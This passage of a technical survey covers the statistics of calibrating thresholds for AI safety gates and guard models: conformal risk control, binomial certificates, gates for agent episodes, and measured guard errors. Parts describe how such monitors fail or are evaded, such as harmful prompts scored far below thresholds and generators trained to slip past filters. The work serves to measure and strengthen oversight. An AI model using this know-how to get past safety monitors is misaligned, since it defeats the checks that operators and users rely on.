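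Learn then Test also suits a gate with two cut-offs and separate targets for false allows and false blocks. Each pair of cut-offs is one candidate, which must pass the tests for both errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried a similar two-part problem on images, with *d* set to 10%. Their most refined procedure missed the targets in 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data, about the maximum that *d* allows.

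### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that needs fewer cases. It picks the most permissive threshold for which

(*n* × measured rate + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*.

The measured rate times *n* is the number of false allows, *k*, so the condition is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *a*. The left side is smallest when *k* is zero, and 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 1% requires *n* to be at least 99. With fewer than 99 harmful cases, no threshold can meet a 1% target, however good the classifier is.

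The extra 1 stands for the next harmful case, whose score the operator hasn't seen yet. If that score were known, the operator could add the case to the calibration set and choose the most permissive threshold that allows at most a share *a* of all *n* + 1 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new case is no more likely than any other to be allowed, so its chance of being a false allow is at most *a*. Without the score, the operator can't compute this threshold, but can assume that the new case will be allowed, which is the worst case. That assumption gives the rule above, whose threshold is at least as strict. A stricter threshold never allows more harmful cases, so the chance of a false allow is still at most *a*.

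With exactly 99 harmful cases, the threshold is the lowest of their scores. The next harmful case is allowed only if it scores lower than all 99, and the chance that it is the lowest of 100 is 1%.

### An average over calibration sets

This 1% is an average over both the calibration data and the new case (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). An operator would see it by repeating the whole procedure many times, each time with a new calibration set, a new threshold and one new harmful case. But an operator usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold for months, and that threshold's own false-allow rate may be above the target.

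How often it is above the target follows from the binomial sum, if no two cases have the same score. For a target of 1%:

| Harmful calibration cases | False allows tolerated by conformal risk control | Chance that the true rate is above 1% | Chance that it is above 2% | False allows tolerated by the 95% binomial bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99 | 0 | 37% | 14% | cannot certify |
| 299 | 2 | 42% | 6% | 0 |
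| 999 | 9 | 46% | under 1% | 4 |

With more data, conformal risk control exceeds the target false-allow rate in a larger share of calibrations, approaching half, but by smaller amounts. The binomial bound exceeds the target in at most 5% of calibrations, but sets stricter thresholds to do so. With 999 harmful cases, those thresholds give an average false-allow rate of 0.5%, half the operator's target.

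The same pattern appears in an experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues on finding polyps in medical images, where the target was to miss no more than 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the miss rates followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about 45% of the splits were above 10%, though some of the spread comes from testing on only 781 images. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits only the average miss rate.

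In the workshop paper *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compare the high-confidence bound with conformal risk control for monitors that watch a language model's output. They recommend the high-confidence bound when a single safety violation would do serious harm and there is enough calibration data. The high-confidence bound also seems the better default for a safety gate that an operator sets once, because the operator relies on a single calibration sample. Conformal risk control makes more sense when an organisation calibrates many gates separately and cares about the total number of false allows, or when it has between 99 and 298 harmful cases and would otherwise have no certificate.

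### Bounding the harmful share of allows

An operator may prefer to promise that at most 1% of allowed cases are harmful. The binomial test also works for this promise if the threshold is fixed in advance, but the sample is now the set of allowed calibration cases. If none of 299 allowed cases is harmful, the test certifies a harmful share of at most 1%. The calibration set must also contain harmful and harmless cases in the same proportions as real traffic.

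If harm makes up 1% of traffic, finding 299 harmful cases takes about 29,900 randomly chosen and labelled cases. To bound the false-allow rate, though, the operator can gather harmful cases separately, for example from past incidents or from testers who try to get past the gate. Those cases have to resemble the harmful ones that will arrive later, which is hard to check. A bound on the harmful share can use ordinary traffic, but it no longer holds if harm becomes more common.

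Searching over thresholds is also harder, because a stricter threshold can raise the harmful share, as in the earlier example of an inversion zone, although it never raises the false-allow rate. The last step in the proof of conformal risk control relies on this one-way property, that the error never rises as the threshold gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two parts. A one-way error makes the chosen threshold stable when one case is added or removed, and that stability gives control of the error. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the one-way property, their rule can produce an expected error arbitrarily close to the maximum. They suggest replacing the error at each threshold with the largest error at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but is only useful if the original error nearly had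 the one-way property.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026, preprint) examines an existing rule for this problem. For a gate, the rule picks the most permissive threshold at which (harmful allows + 1)/(all allows) is at most the target. The paper constructs a case in which the rule's guarantee fails. A simpler example is a score unrelated to harm, used on traffic where 11% of cases are harmful. The harmful share of allowed cases is then 11% at every threshold, so no threshold can meet a target of 10%. But the rule still approves one whenever the ten lowest-scoring calibration cases happen to be harmless, which has a 31% chance. A false-allow rate of 1%, by contrast, can be reached even with such a score, by allowing only 1% of cases.

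As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose starting from a threshold that an independent sample has shown to be safe with some margin, and searching only a short distance beyond it. They also point out that small errors in the calculation grow when the gate accepts few cases. If the proof leaves a slack of 0.1 percentage points averaged over all cases, but the gate accepts only 5% of cases, the slack in the error rate among accepted cases is 2 percentage points.

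The best-known high-confidence method for this target is selection with guaranteed risk (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), which bounds the error rate among the cases a classifier decides. It runs a binary search over the sorted confidence scores, computes an exact binomial bound at each step, and divides *d* by the number of steps. With 1,000 calibration cases there are ten steps, so each bound can have at most a 0.5% chance of failing. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% then requires at least 528 decided cases with no errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead test thresholds in a fixed order, which avoids dividing *d* but may stop early if the error rate happens to be high at the strictest thresholds.

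Any such method must decline a minimum share of cases. If a share *μ* of all cases would be errors and the target share among accepted cases is *a*, that minimum is (*μ* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), according to the preprint *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026). If 10% of traffic is harmful and the target is 1%, the gate must withhold at least 9.1% of cases even with a perfect score. In one of Kotte's examples, a 3-billion-parameter model extracts names from text with an average error of 42%, so it must withhold at least 35.6% of its answers to meet a 10% target. Operators can calculate this minimum before they calibrate anything.

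### Sequences of decisions

An agent may propose many actions in one task, and a single false allow can cause harm. Suppose an episode has up to 20 steps and the operator wants the gate to allow a harmful action in at most 1% of episodes. Ray uses the union bound, under which the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the chances at each step. Dividing 1% by 20 gives a target of 0.05% per harmful action. Conformal risk control then needs 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.0005, or at least 1,999 harmful cases. With exactly 1,999, the gate may not allow any of them. A 95% binomial bound at the same target needs 5,990 cases.

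The union bound doesn't require the steps to be independent. It is loose mainly because it assumes that the agent might propose something harmful at every step. Ray's proof uses the expected number of harmful proposals per episode times the false-allow rate. An operator who knew that episodes contain at most two harmful proposals on average could set the target at 0.5% per action and would need only 199 harmful cases. But the operator would need evidence for that average, which may change once the gate starts blocking actions and the agent tries again.

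The union bound is also loose when failures cluster. If an agent repeats the same disguised action five times in a task, the gate may allow all five, and the bound counts five failures even though only one episode went wrong.

Ray avoids the factor of 20 by treating a whole episode as a single calibration case. The gate fails on an episode if it allows any harmful step, which happens when the lowest score among the harmful steps is below the threshold. That lowest score becomes the episode's score, and conformal risk control applies as before. A 1% target requires 99 episodes, whatever their length. But the calibration episodes must be exchangeable with the ones the gate will handle, a stronger assumption than exchangeability of single harmful actions. Episodes recorded without a gate may not satisfy this assumption, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next.

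The result again depends on which episodes are in the denominator. An episode without a harmful step can't fail, so it counts as a success at any threshold. If an operator calibrates on 999 ordinary episodes, of which nine contain a harmful step, a gate that allows everything fails on only those nine. It meets a 1% limit, since (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%. Schirmer and colleagues instead calibrate only on unsafe sequences, which bounds the share of unsafe sequences that the monitor misses.

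Their definition of success is weaker, though. A sequence counts as missed only if the monitor never raises an alarm, so an alarm after the harmful part still counts as a detection. That may be acceptable for text that a user can disregard, and Schirmer and colleagues report the delay separately. It would be the wrong measure for a payment, which calls for Ray's requirement that every harmful step be stopped.

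Schirmer and colleagues tested the bound on missed detections using step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, counting a solution as unsafe if its final answer was wrong. Both conformal risk control and the high-confidence bound kept misses below the chosen level. But when that level was low, the monitor raised many false alarms, and it raised more for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for a version of Mistral-7B that solved 26%.

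### Certificates that hold at every moment

All the bounds above assume that the operator fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. If the operator instead retests a threshold every week until it passes, a bad threshold has another chance to pass each time. Anytime-valid methods allow continuous checking.

For a fixed threshold, an anytime-valid test works like a series of bets against the claim that at least 5% of allowed cases are harmful. The operator starts with 1 unit of wealth and bets on each allowed case. With a bet of size *λ*, a harmless case multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.05*λ* and a harmful one multiplies it by 1 − 0.95*λ*. If the claim is true, the bets break even or lose on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the betting goes on. If the wealth does reach 20, the operator can certify the threshold at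 that moment with 95% confidence.

The largest possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95 after each harmless allow. The wealth reaches 20 after 59 harmless allows in a row, the same number as in the zero-error rule, but a single harmful allow reduces it to zero. With a bet half that size, the certificate comes later, after 116 harmless allows in a row, but the wealth can recover from errors. A harmful allow only halves it, and 27 more harmless allows make up for the loss.

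Khosravi and Huo (*Conformal Selective Acting*, 2026 preprint) run one such betting process for each of 15 thresholds and deploy the most permissive threshold certified so far. In their example, a hospital retrains its medical AI assistant every week, so the model and its scores keep changing. They prove that, with high probability, the error rate among released answers stays below the target plus a slack term at every moment. The slack shrinks as more answers are released, so it is largest at the start, even though Khosravi and Huo want to protect the hospital from an early cluster of failures.

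The method requires labels soon after each decision. In the hospital example, an automatic checker labels each answer. Few safety gates have such a checker, and an operator may learn only weeks later, or never, that an allowed action was harmful. The proof also assumes that errors become more common as the threshold becomes more permissive, and that any drift during an interval is limited.

Adaptive conformal inference gives a weaker guarantee. It moves the threshold after each case so that the long-run average error ends up near the target. Kotte shows that this result follows from the algebra of the update and gives no finite-sample guarantee on the error rate among accepted cases. The long-run average can also end up near the target after a run of early failures, even if those failures were irreversible.

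Estimation can also undermine an anytime-valid guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues tested e-valuators, which apply a betting method within a single sequence, using the ratio of how likely its scores are for wrong answers to how likely they are for right ones. The guaranteed limit on false alarms holds for the true ratio, but in practice a model has to estimate it. On Mistral-7B, the anytime version exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate at the 5% and 10% levels.

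### What can void or empty a certificate

These proofs depend mainly on exchangeability, which an operator can't verify for cases that haven't arrived yet. Ray's certificate for the false-allow rate requires it only among harmful cases, so a new kind of attack weakens the certificate but a change in harmless traffic doesn't. If an attacker can raise the chance of a false allow by up to *η* at each step, Ray's limit for an episode rises above the original target by *η* times the number of steps. With 20 steps, a 1% target and an *η* of half a percentage point, the limit becomes 11%. An operator can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only with a proven value of *η* that is smaller than the target divided by the number of steps, which here is 0.05%.

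Kotte found that when language models were moved to a different dataset after calibration, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adaptive conformal inference did no better at any of the seven step sizes tried. The base error on the new data was above the target, so any valid method would have had to withhold many answers. An anytime-valid monitor that received every label certified none of the 16 transfers.

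A certificate can also be valid but useless. Ray calibrated 23 judges on a benchmark with 35 harmful instructions, using half of them at a time. At a 5% target, every judge ended up with a threshold that blocks everything. This would have happened however good the judges were, because half of 35 is at most 18, and even with no false allows the rule gives 1/(18 + 1), or 5.3%, which is above the target. At a 10% target, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, let through 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

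### Guarantees for individual inputs

A marginal guarantee doesn't give the chance of error in a particular case, which is what the person affected by a decision, or the operator looking at one suspicious payment, would like to know. If 5% of harmful cases are borderline, a gate that misses a fifth of those and none of the rest has a false-allow rate of exactly 1%. About 15 of 299 harmful calibration cases would be borderline, and zero misses on 15 cases certifies only that the false-allow rate for that group is at most 18%.

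More data of the same kind is not enough to give a guarantee for each input. *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees* (Sammut, 2025), a set of workshop slides, restates a theorem that Barber proved in 2020. The theorem covers any method that gives a confidence interval for the chance of error at each input, where the interval is valid whatever the distribution of the data. If every exact input has zero probability of appearing, the average width of the interval can't shrink to zero, however large the calibration set. This is because, without further assumptions, only calibration cases with exactly the same input carry information about that input's chance of error, and there won't be any.

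According to Sammut, the natural assumption that similar inputs have similar chances of error usually fails at the classifier's own decision boundary. In the earlier example with unequal losses, the gate blocks when the probability of harm is above 9.1%. Its chance of error therefore jumps from 9.1% just below that threshold, where it allows, to 90.9% just above it, where it blocks. The chance of error is continuous at the boundary only if the classifier switches its answer where both classes are equally likely, and a safety gate that treats false allows as worse than false blocks switches at a lower probability of harm. One could instead assume that the probability of harm itself varies smoothly, but the calibration set can't confirm that assumption either.

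Guarantees for a limited number of groups remain possible. Sammut divides the inputs into groups and gives each an interval of ±√(ln(2/*d*)/(2*N*)), where *N* is the number of calibration cases in the group. At 95% confidence (*d* = 0.05), 299 cases give an interval of about ±8 percentage points, and narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 18,400 cases. Groups can differ greatly. For an image classifier that is wrong on about 20% of all images, one group had an interval from 38.8% to 84.6% and another from 0 to 1.3%.

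An operator could use the binomial test in the same way to certify the false-allow rate separately for each kind of attack or each currency. Certifying a rate of at most 1% in each of ten groups, with 95% confidence that all ten certificates are right, takes 528 harmful cases per group with no false allows, or 5,280 in total. The test doesn't work for a group defined by the score itself, such as the band just below the threshold. Every harmful case in that band is a false allow by definition, so the false-allow rate there is always 100%. The operator can only measure what share of the cases in the band are harmful.

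A classifier can guarantee that each individual answer is correct under a much stronger assumption, which El-Yaniv and Wiener studied in 2010. They assume that the labels contain no noise and that some rule in a known set is always right. The classifier keeps every rule that agrees with all the labelled data. It answers when all the remaining rules agree and abstains otherwise. The correct rule is always among those that remain, so any answer they agree on is correct.

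Suppose an action is harmful exactly when some measured quantity exceeds an unknown cut-off. Among the labelled cases, the highest harmless value is 0.40 and the lowest harmful value is 0.52. The cut-off must lie between them, so the gate can allow anything up to 0.40, block anything at or above 0.52 and abstain in between, with no risk of error. It also abstains rarely. A new case falls in the gap only if it would be the highest harmless or the lowest harmful case in the enlarged set. With *n* labelled cases, the chance of that is at most 2/(*n* + 1) by exchangeability, which is 1% when *n* = 199.

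One mislabelled case can invalidate the guarantee. If a reviewer mistakenly marks a case at 0.70 as harmless, no cut-off fits all the data and the method has no rules left. A wrong label can also eliminate the correct rule but leave others, and then the classifier makes errors even when all the remaining rules agree. The same happens when the classifier's inputs don't fully determine harm, as with a payment that is fraudulent for one customer and ordinary for another. A larger set of rules is more likely to contain a correct one, but its rules agree less often, and if every possible labelling is allowed they agree only on inputs already in the data. Wiener and El-Yaniv later extended the approach to noisy labels with a weaker guarantee, that the classifier's answers match those of the best rule in the set, though that rule may itself be wrong about a given case.

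## Measurements of guard models: where their errors fall

A guard model is a language model used as a safety classifier. In the bell-curve example, about two-thirds of the false allows scored within half a standard deviation of the threshold, but that result followed from the assumed curves. Real guards could make their mistakes anywhere on the scale. None of the studies in this section reports false allows by distance from the threshold, though two give enough figures to work out part of this breakdown.

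### Errors among the less confident verdicts

In the preprint *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Each general-purpose model chose whether to flag each item. An item's score is the probability the model gave to "flag", rescaled so that the probabilities of the two options add up to 1, and the threshold is 0.5. Confidence is the probability of the chosen option, so the least confident verdicts are those with scores closest to the threshold.

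Hu then set aside the less confident half of the verdicts and measured the error rate on the rest. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Error rate, all items | Error rate, more confident half | Share of errors in the less confident half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

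The last column would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness. Errors in these models therefore cluster towards the threshold, although "near" here covers half of all verdicts.

The figures combine false allows and false blocks, and most of Gemma's errors are false blocks. It blocks 27.2% of harmless items and allows 7.5% of harmful ones. OLMo allows 54.1% of harmful items and blocks 9.8% of harmless ones, so about 85% of its errors are false allows. Its errors are also the least concentrated near the threshold of any model in the table. Its error rates imply that between 28% and 46% of its false allows are in the more confident half, depending on how many of the errors in that half are false blocks. OLMo is only one weak general-purpose model, so dedicated guards may differ.

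ShieldGemma, a dedicated guard, allowed 50.2% of harmful items in Hu's comparison. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and content outside a guard's policy may get a low score without any sign of uncertainty.

### Harmful prompts scored far below the threshold

More direct evidence comes from the preprint *Beyond Red-Teaming* by Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), who trained BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B as toxicity classifiers. They tested each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless statements and chose two thresholds. The standard threshold gives the best balance between the two error rates, and the strict one is the lowest score of any harmful test statement. The precision and recall they report at each threshold are enough to reconstruct how many cases fall in each band:

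| Classifier | Score | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BERT | below 0.13 | 0 | 41 |
| BERT | 0.13 to 0.48 | 14 | 53 |
| BERT | above 0.48 | 86 | 6 |
| GPT-2 | below 0.15 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 to 0.37 | 15 | 58 |
| GPT-2 | above 0.37 | 85 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | below 0.80 | 0 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | above 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

BERT's standard threshold is 0.48, and all 14 of its false allows scored between 0.13 and 0.48. The middle band had to contain them all, because its lower edge is defined as the lowest harmful score. A gate that abstained there would have let no harmful statement through, but the band is so wide that the gate would also have withheld a decision on more than half of the harmless ones.

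Kezins and colleagues also ran the classifiers on a larger sample of 10,000 harmful prompts and found false allows at much lower scores. All three classifiers gave some of these prompts scores between 0.002 and 0.070, including the Llama classifier, which missed nothing in the smaller test. But zero misses in 100 cases is weak evidence of a low false-allow rate. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, it would only put the rate below about 3%, which is consistent with up to about 300 misses in 10,000.

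In the preprint, Kezins and colleagues mainly looked for whole regions of harmful content that a classifier scores as safe. Each classifier converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a score. The researchers drew a box around the lists from harmful prompts, with a lower and upper limit for each number. The weighted sum is lowest at the corner where each number with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each number with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, the classifier blocks everything in the box. No configuration passed this test at either threshold, with one large box or several smaller ones.

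This result is weaker than it sounds. The single box enclosed all 10,000 prompts, including some with scores far below the threshold, so it was bound to fail. The worst corner may not correspond to any real text, and Kezins and colleagues can't convert it back into a prompt. Their proof also covers only the last layer. A less strict version of the test fits bell-shaped distributions to the harmful prompts and calculates how much of each distribution scores above the standard threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. But Llama caught all 100 harmful test statements and BERT caught 86, so the fitted distributions don't match the test data well, and the low scores of actual harmful prompts are the stronger finding.

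Other guards may have the same weakness. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared safety models and anomaly detectors at the threshold where each catches 95% of harmful texts. On two collections of offensive and hateful language, the best existing method blocked 75.2% and 61.7% of harmless prompts. In the bell-curve example with disguised cases, letting through the same 5% of harmful texts meant blocking only 12% of harmless ones. The real detectors therefore scored the lowest 5% of harmful texts below most of the harmless prompts. Some of this overlap may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful, since a guard's policy may allow some texts that a hate-speech dataset labels offensive.

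Ganguly and colleagues' own detector learns what ordinary prompts look like and flags text that differs. It blocked only 2.0% and 3.5% of harmless prompts. But the harmful texts came from the hate-speech collections and the harmless ones from instructions to AI assistants, so differences in style could have made the two easier to separate.

### Reasoning and near-certain errors

Some guards write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, a peer-reviewed study presented at the EACL conference, compared guards with and without this step. One was a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for safety classification, which they tested on nine sets of prompts and responses:

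| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Harmful cases caught with at most 1% false blocks | 40.0% | 13.8% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning guard blocks 15.3% of harmless cases. An operator who can tolerate blocking only 1% has to raise the threshold, and the guard then allows about 86% of harmful cases, compared with 60% without reasoning. This happens because most scores with reasoning, including those of the errors, are below 0.1 or above 0.9, whereas many of the errors without reasoning score between 0.3 and 0.7. Harmless cases that score near 1 score as high as the clearest harmful ones, so a threshold high enough to allow them also allows most harmful cases.

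To see how the scores became so extreme, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token (a word or piece of a word) and asked for a verdict. For one harmless prompt, which requested a 60-second YouTube script about making money with AI tools, the probability of "unsafe" started at 9% and reached 99% after the reasoning turned to scams and get-rich-quick schemes. Average probabilities also rose across other false blocks. Some rise was inevitable because every false block must end above 50%, but a false block doesn't have to end near 100%. The experiment traced only false blocks, so it doesn't show whether reasoning creates false allows in the same way.

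*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a preprint on guards for images and text, reports an even more extreme distribution. Its reasoning guard scored 99.8% of cases at practically zero or one. When the threshold allowed only 1% false blocks, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful cases it catches).

### Why abstaining on middling scores misses these errors

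A gate that abstains on scores from 0.3 to 0.7 still allows a toxic prompt that scores 0.07, and it still decides cases where a reasoning guard gives a near-certain score that is wrong. If 99.8% of scores are at zero or one, abstaining in that band can prevent errors on at most 0.2% of cases, however many the guard gets wrong in total.

To include a harmful prompt with a score of 0.002, the abstention band would have to start at or below 0.002, and the gate would then allow almost no prompts. Finding such cases requires a signal other than the score.

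For reasoning guards, the score without reasoning can provide that signal. Chegini and colleagues averaged QwQ-32B's scores with and without reasoning on a related task, detecting answers that the source documents don't support. The average was slightly more accurate than reasoning alone, at 86.0% against 85.8%. With at most 1% false alarms, it caught 58.0% of unsupported answers, compared with 39.2% with reasoning and 51.8% without. Averaging wouldn't help with a harmful prompt that gets a very low score both with and without reasoning.

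### Training a generator to stay away from the boundary

Where a guard's errors fall also depends on the cases it receives. Developers may train a text generator to avoid having its output filtered. Ball and Haupt argue in the preprint *Don't Walk the Line* (2026) that this often pushes outputs towards the filter's threshold, where they look just safe enough to pass. The argument is plausible, since a reward for passing doesn't increase when an output is safer than it needs to be. But the experiments don't measure this shift, because they compare Ball and Haupt's method with the original models, not with models trained to avoid the filter.

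Ball and Haupt's remedy, Boundary Guidance, adds |*t* − 0.5| to the generator's reward, where *t* is the filter's score and 0.5 its threshold. This term is largest for outputs scored as clearly safe or clearly harmful. They prove that if the value of showing an output falls as its score rises, and the value of blocking it rises, the system gets the least value from outputs that score at the best threshold, as in the earlier example with unequal losses. The theorem doesn't imply that most outputs, or most errors, are near the threshold.

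Ball and Haupt trained four generators on 7,880 prompts, including jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), harmful questions and ordinary requests. Llama Guard 2 was the filter, and a separate reward model scored usefulness. GPT-4.1 then judged the outputs that passed the filter. Blocked outputs automatically received the best harm score and the worst helpfulness score.

| Generator | Harm, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
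|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 → 0.17 | 2.13 → 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 → 0.04 | 2.72 → 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 → 0.04 | 2.63 → 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 → 0.03 | 2.77 → 2.71 |

Judged harm fell in every case. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose significantly for the 0.5B and Gemma models and didn't change significantly for the other two. These results come from single training runs, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. If GPT-4.1 fails to detect the same disguised harm as the filter, measured harm could fall without any drop in actual harm.

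The added reward also does not depend on whether an output is harmful. A harmful output with a score of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.1, which would rise to 0.4 if the score fell to 0.1. Training could therefore turn an uncertain false allow into a confident one. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method may produce more outputs on which the filter is confident but wrong.

They also tried rewarding the generator for responses with higher harm scores when a separate classifier rated the prompt as harmful, hoping that the filter would catch those responses more easily. Instead, judged harm rose for three of the four generators, and helpfulness fell for all four. The generators seemed to refuse harmful requests less often, and the filter didn't catch all of the more explicit responses.

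### Confidence and observed accuracy

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 80% of cases with a score of 0.8 are harmful. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by the size of each group. A group with 95% confidence and 80% accuracy has a gap of 15 percentage points.

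All six general-purpose models in Hu's study were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a constant fitted to labelled data. The constant was 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. At 9.0, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.62. The correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it did not change the order of the cases or move any of them across 0.5. It can move a case into a fixed abstention band, but a gate that abstains on the least confident 20% will abstain on the same cases as before.

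Better-calibrated confidence scores can be worse at identifying wrong verdicts. When Hu asked the models to state their confidence from 1 to 10, the stated values were better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, but the token probabilities were better at identifying which verdicts were wrong. Chegini and colleagues found a similar weakness in confidence stated from 0 to 100. For QwQ-32B without reasoning, stated confidence caught 10.0% of harmful cases with at most 1% false blocks, compared with 30.6% for token probabilities. One likely reason is that models state only a few distinct values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

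A low average calibration error can also hide a high false-allow rate. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo had the lowest calibration error, 12.7%, and the highest false-allow rate. Splitting its calibration error by true label reveals the imbalance, with 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on harmless ones. Even a perfectly calibrated score would show some gap, though. If eight of ten cases with a score of 0.8 are harmful and the classifier blocks all ten, it is right about the eight harmful cases and wrong about the two harmless ones.

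Dedicated guards are also overconfident, according to a 2025 audit of nine guards on twelve benchmarks by Liu and colleagues. The preprint *Safety Reconstructed* by Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) comes closest to reporting errors by score band. It gives the share of all cases in which a guard's verdict is wrong despite more than 90% confidence, but doesn't separate false allows from false blocks. Qwen3Guard had a high rate of these confident errors, although it ranked harmful cases above harmless ones better than any other guard in the comparison.

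Lek and colleagues propose a guard that hides parts of a text and compares how well it can restore them under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe". Its average calibration error was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. When the researchers revealed prompts a little at a time, existing guards' scores often jumped to near-certainty at a single suspicious phrase, while the new guard's scores changed more gradually.

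A middling score from an uncalibrated classifier may not indicate much uncertainty. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a preprint on a gateway that screens agents' tool calls for prompt injection, tried different positions for an uncertain band in the first classifier's scores and sent the cases inside it to a second guard. In some positions, at least 97% of the cases in the band belonged to one class, so even a perfect second guard could improve at most 80 of 3,000 decisions compared with giving every case the same answer. When the band was split evenly between the classes, a version of Llama Guard 3 with a threshold tuned to the band achieved 70% of the possible gain.

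### Entropy as a signal for abstaining

Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are. If the model assigns probability *p* to harm, the entropy of its verdict is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at both 0.01 and 0.99. Abstaining when entropy is high therefore means abstaining on scores near 0.5. A harmful case with a score of 0.01 has the same low entropy as one with a score of 0.99, even though the gate allows the first and blocks the second.

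Entropy also doesn't reflect the different losses from the two errors. With the earlier losses of 100 and 10, reviews were most useful near a 9.1% chance of harm, but a gate that reviews the highest-entropy cases uses its budget on those with a chance of harm around 50%.

Semantic entropy extends entropy to language models that write free text. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. It fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. In the preprint *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many such answers from Qwen3-4B on general-knowledge questions. These wrong answers had zero entropy, as did many correct ones, so no entropy threshold could separate the two.

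Phillips and colleagues combined entropy with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether its answer will be correct. On biomedical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model using entropy alone had to abstain on nearly every question to get its error rate below 15%. Adding the probe lowered the achievable error rate. The combination usually helped on other data too, but on the hardest medical questions it didn't reliably bring the error rates of semantic entropy closer to their targets. The tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and short factual questions, so they don't show how often guard models fail in this way. *CorrectGuard* applies a similar idea to guard models.

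### Ambiguous labels near the boundary

Measurements like these can show how often a guard disagrees with a set of labels, and at which scores. Those disagreements are the guard's errors only if the labels are correct. *GLiGuard* (2026), a preprint on another guard, includes a manual review of some of that guard's errors. A substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels, such as "safe" for content that a reasonable reviewer would flag.

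Such labels can make errors seem more concentrated near the threshold than they are. Suppose people are evenly split on 10% of cases, and the benchmark records one person's answer for each. Any guard will disagree with about half of these labels, or 5% of all cases. A well-calibrated guard gives these cases scores near 0.5, so the disagreements look like errors near the threshold. A wrong label on a clear case has the opposite effect, because it makes a correct and confident verdict look like a confident error.

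People rated the toxicity of statements in ToxiGen, one of Hu's benchmarks, from 1 to 5, and Hu excluded those rated 3. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the statements most likely to score near the threshold. Hu also had two other AI models relabel 150 items from the remaining six benchmarks. Their agreement with the original labels, measured by kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

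Agreement on labels for agents' actions may be much lower. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a preprint on guards for agents, reports a kappa of only 0.52. In its comparison of two Claude models, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.351 for Sonnet and 0.373 for Haiku. Disagreement over labels could account for a gap this small, according to the preprint.

Counting false allows by score band would require several labels per case, a separate count for cases on which people disagree, and a large sample of low-scoring cases. A few hundred test cases can show that some errors are near the threshold, but they may include none of the harmful prompts that score 0.002.

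## Calibration trials: estimated thresholds against certified thresholds

In a calibration trial, researchers set a threshold on one labelled sample, then use another to measure the error rate that the threshold is meant to limit. They repeat this many times and count how often that rate exceeds the target. With an estimated threshold, it does so in about half of the trials if the target is strict enough to require some abstention.

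### Why an estimated threshold fails about half the time

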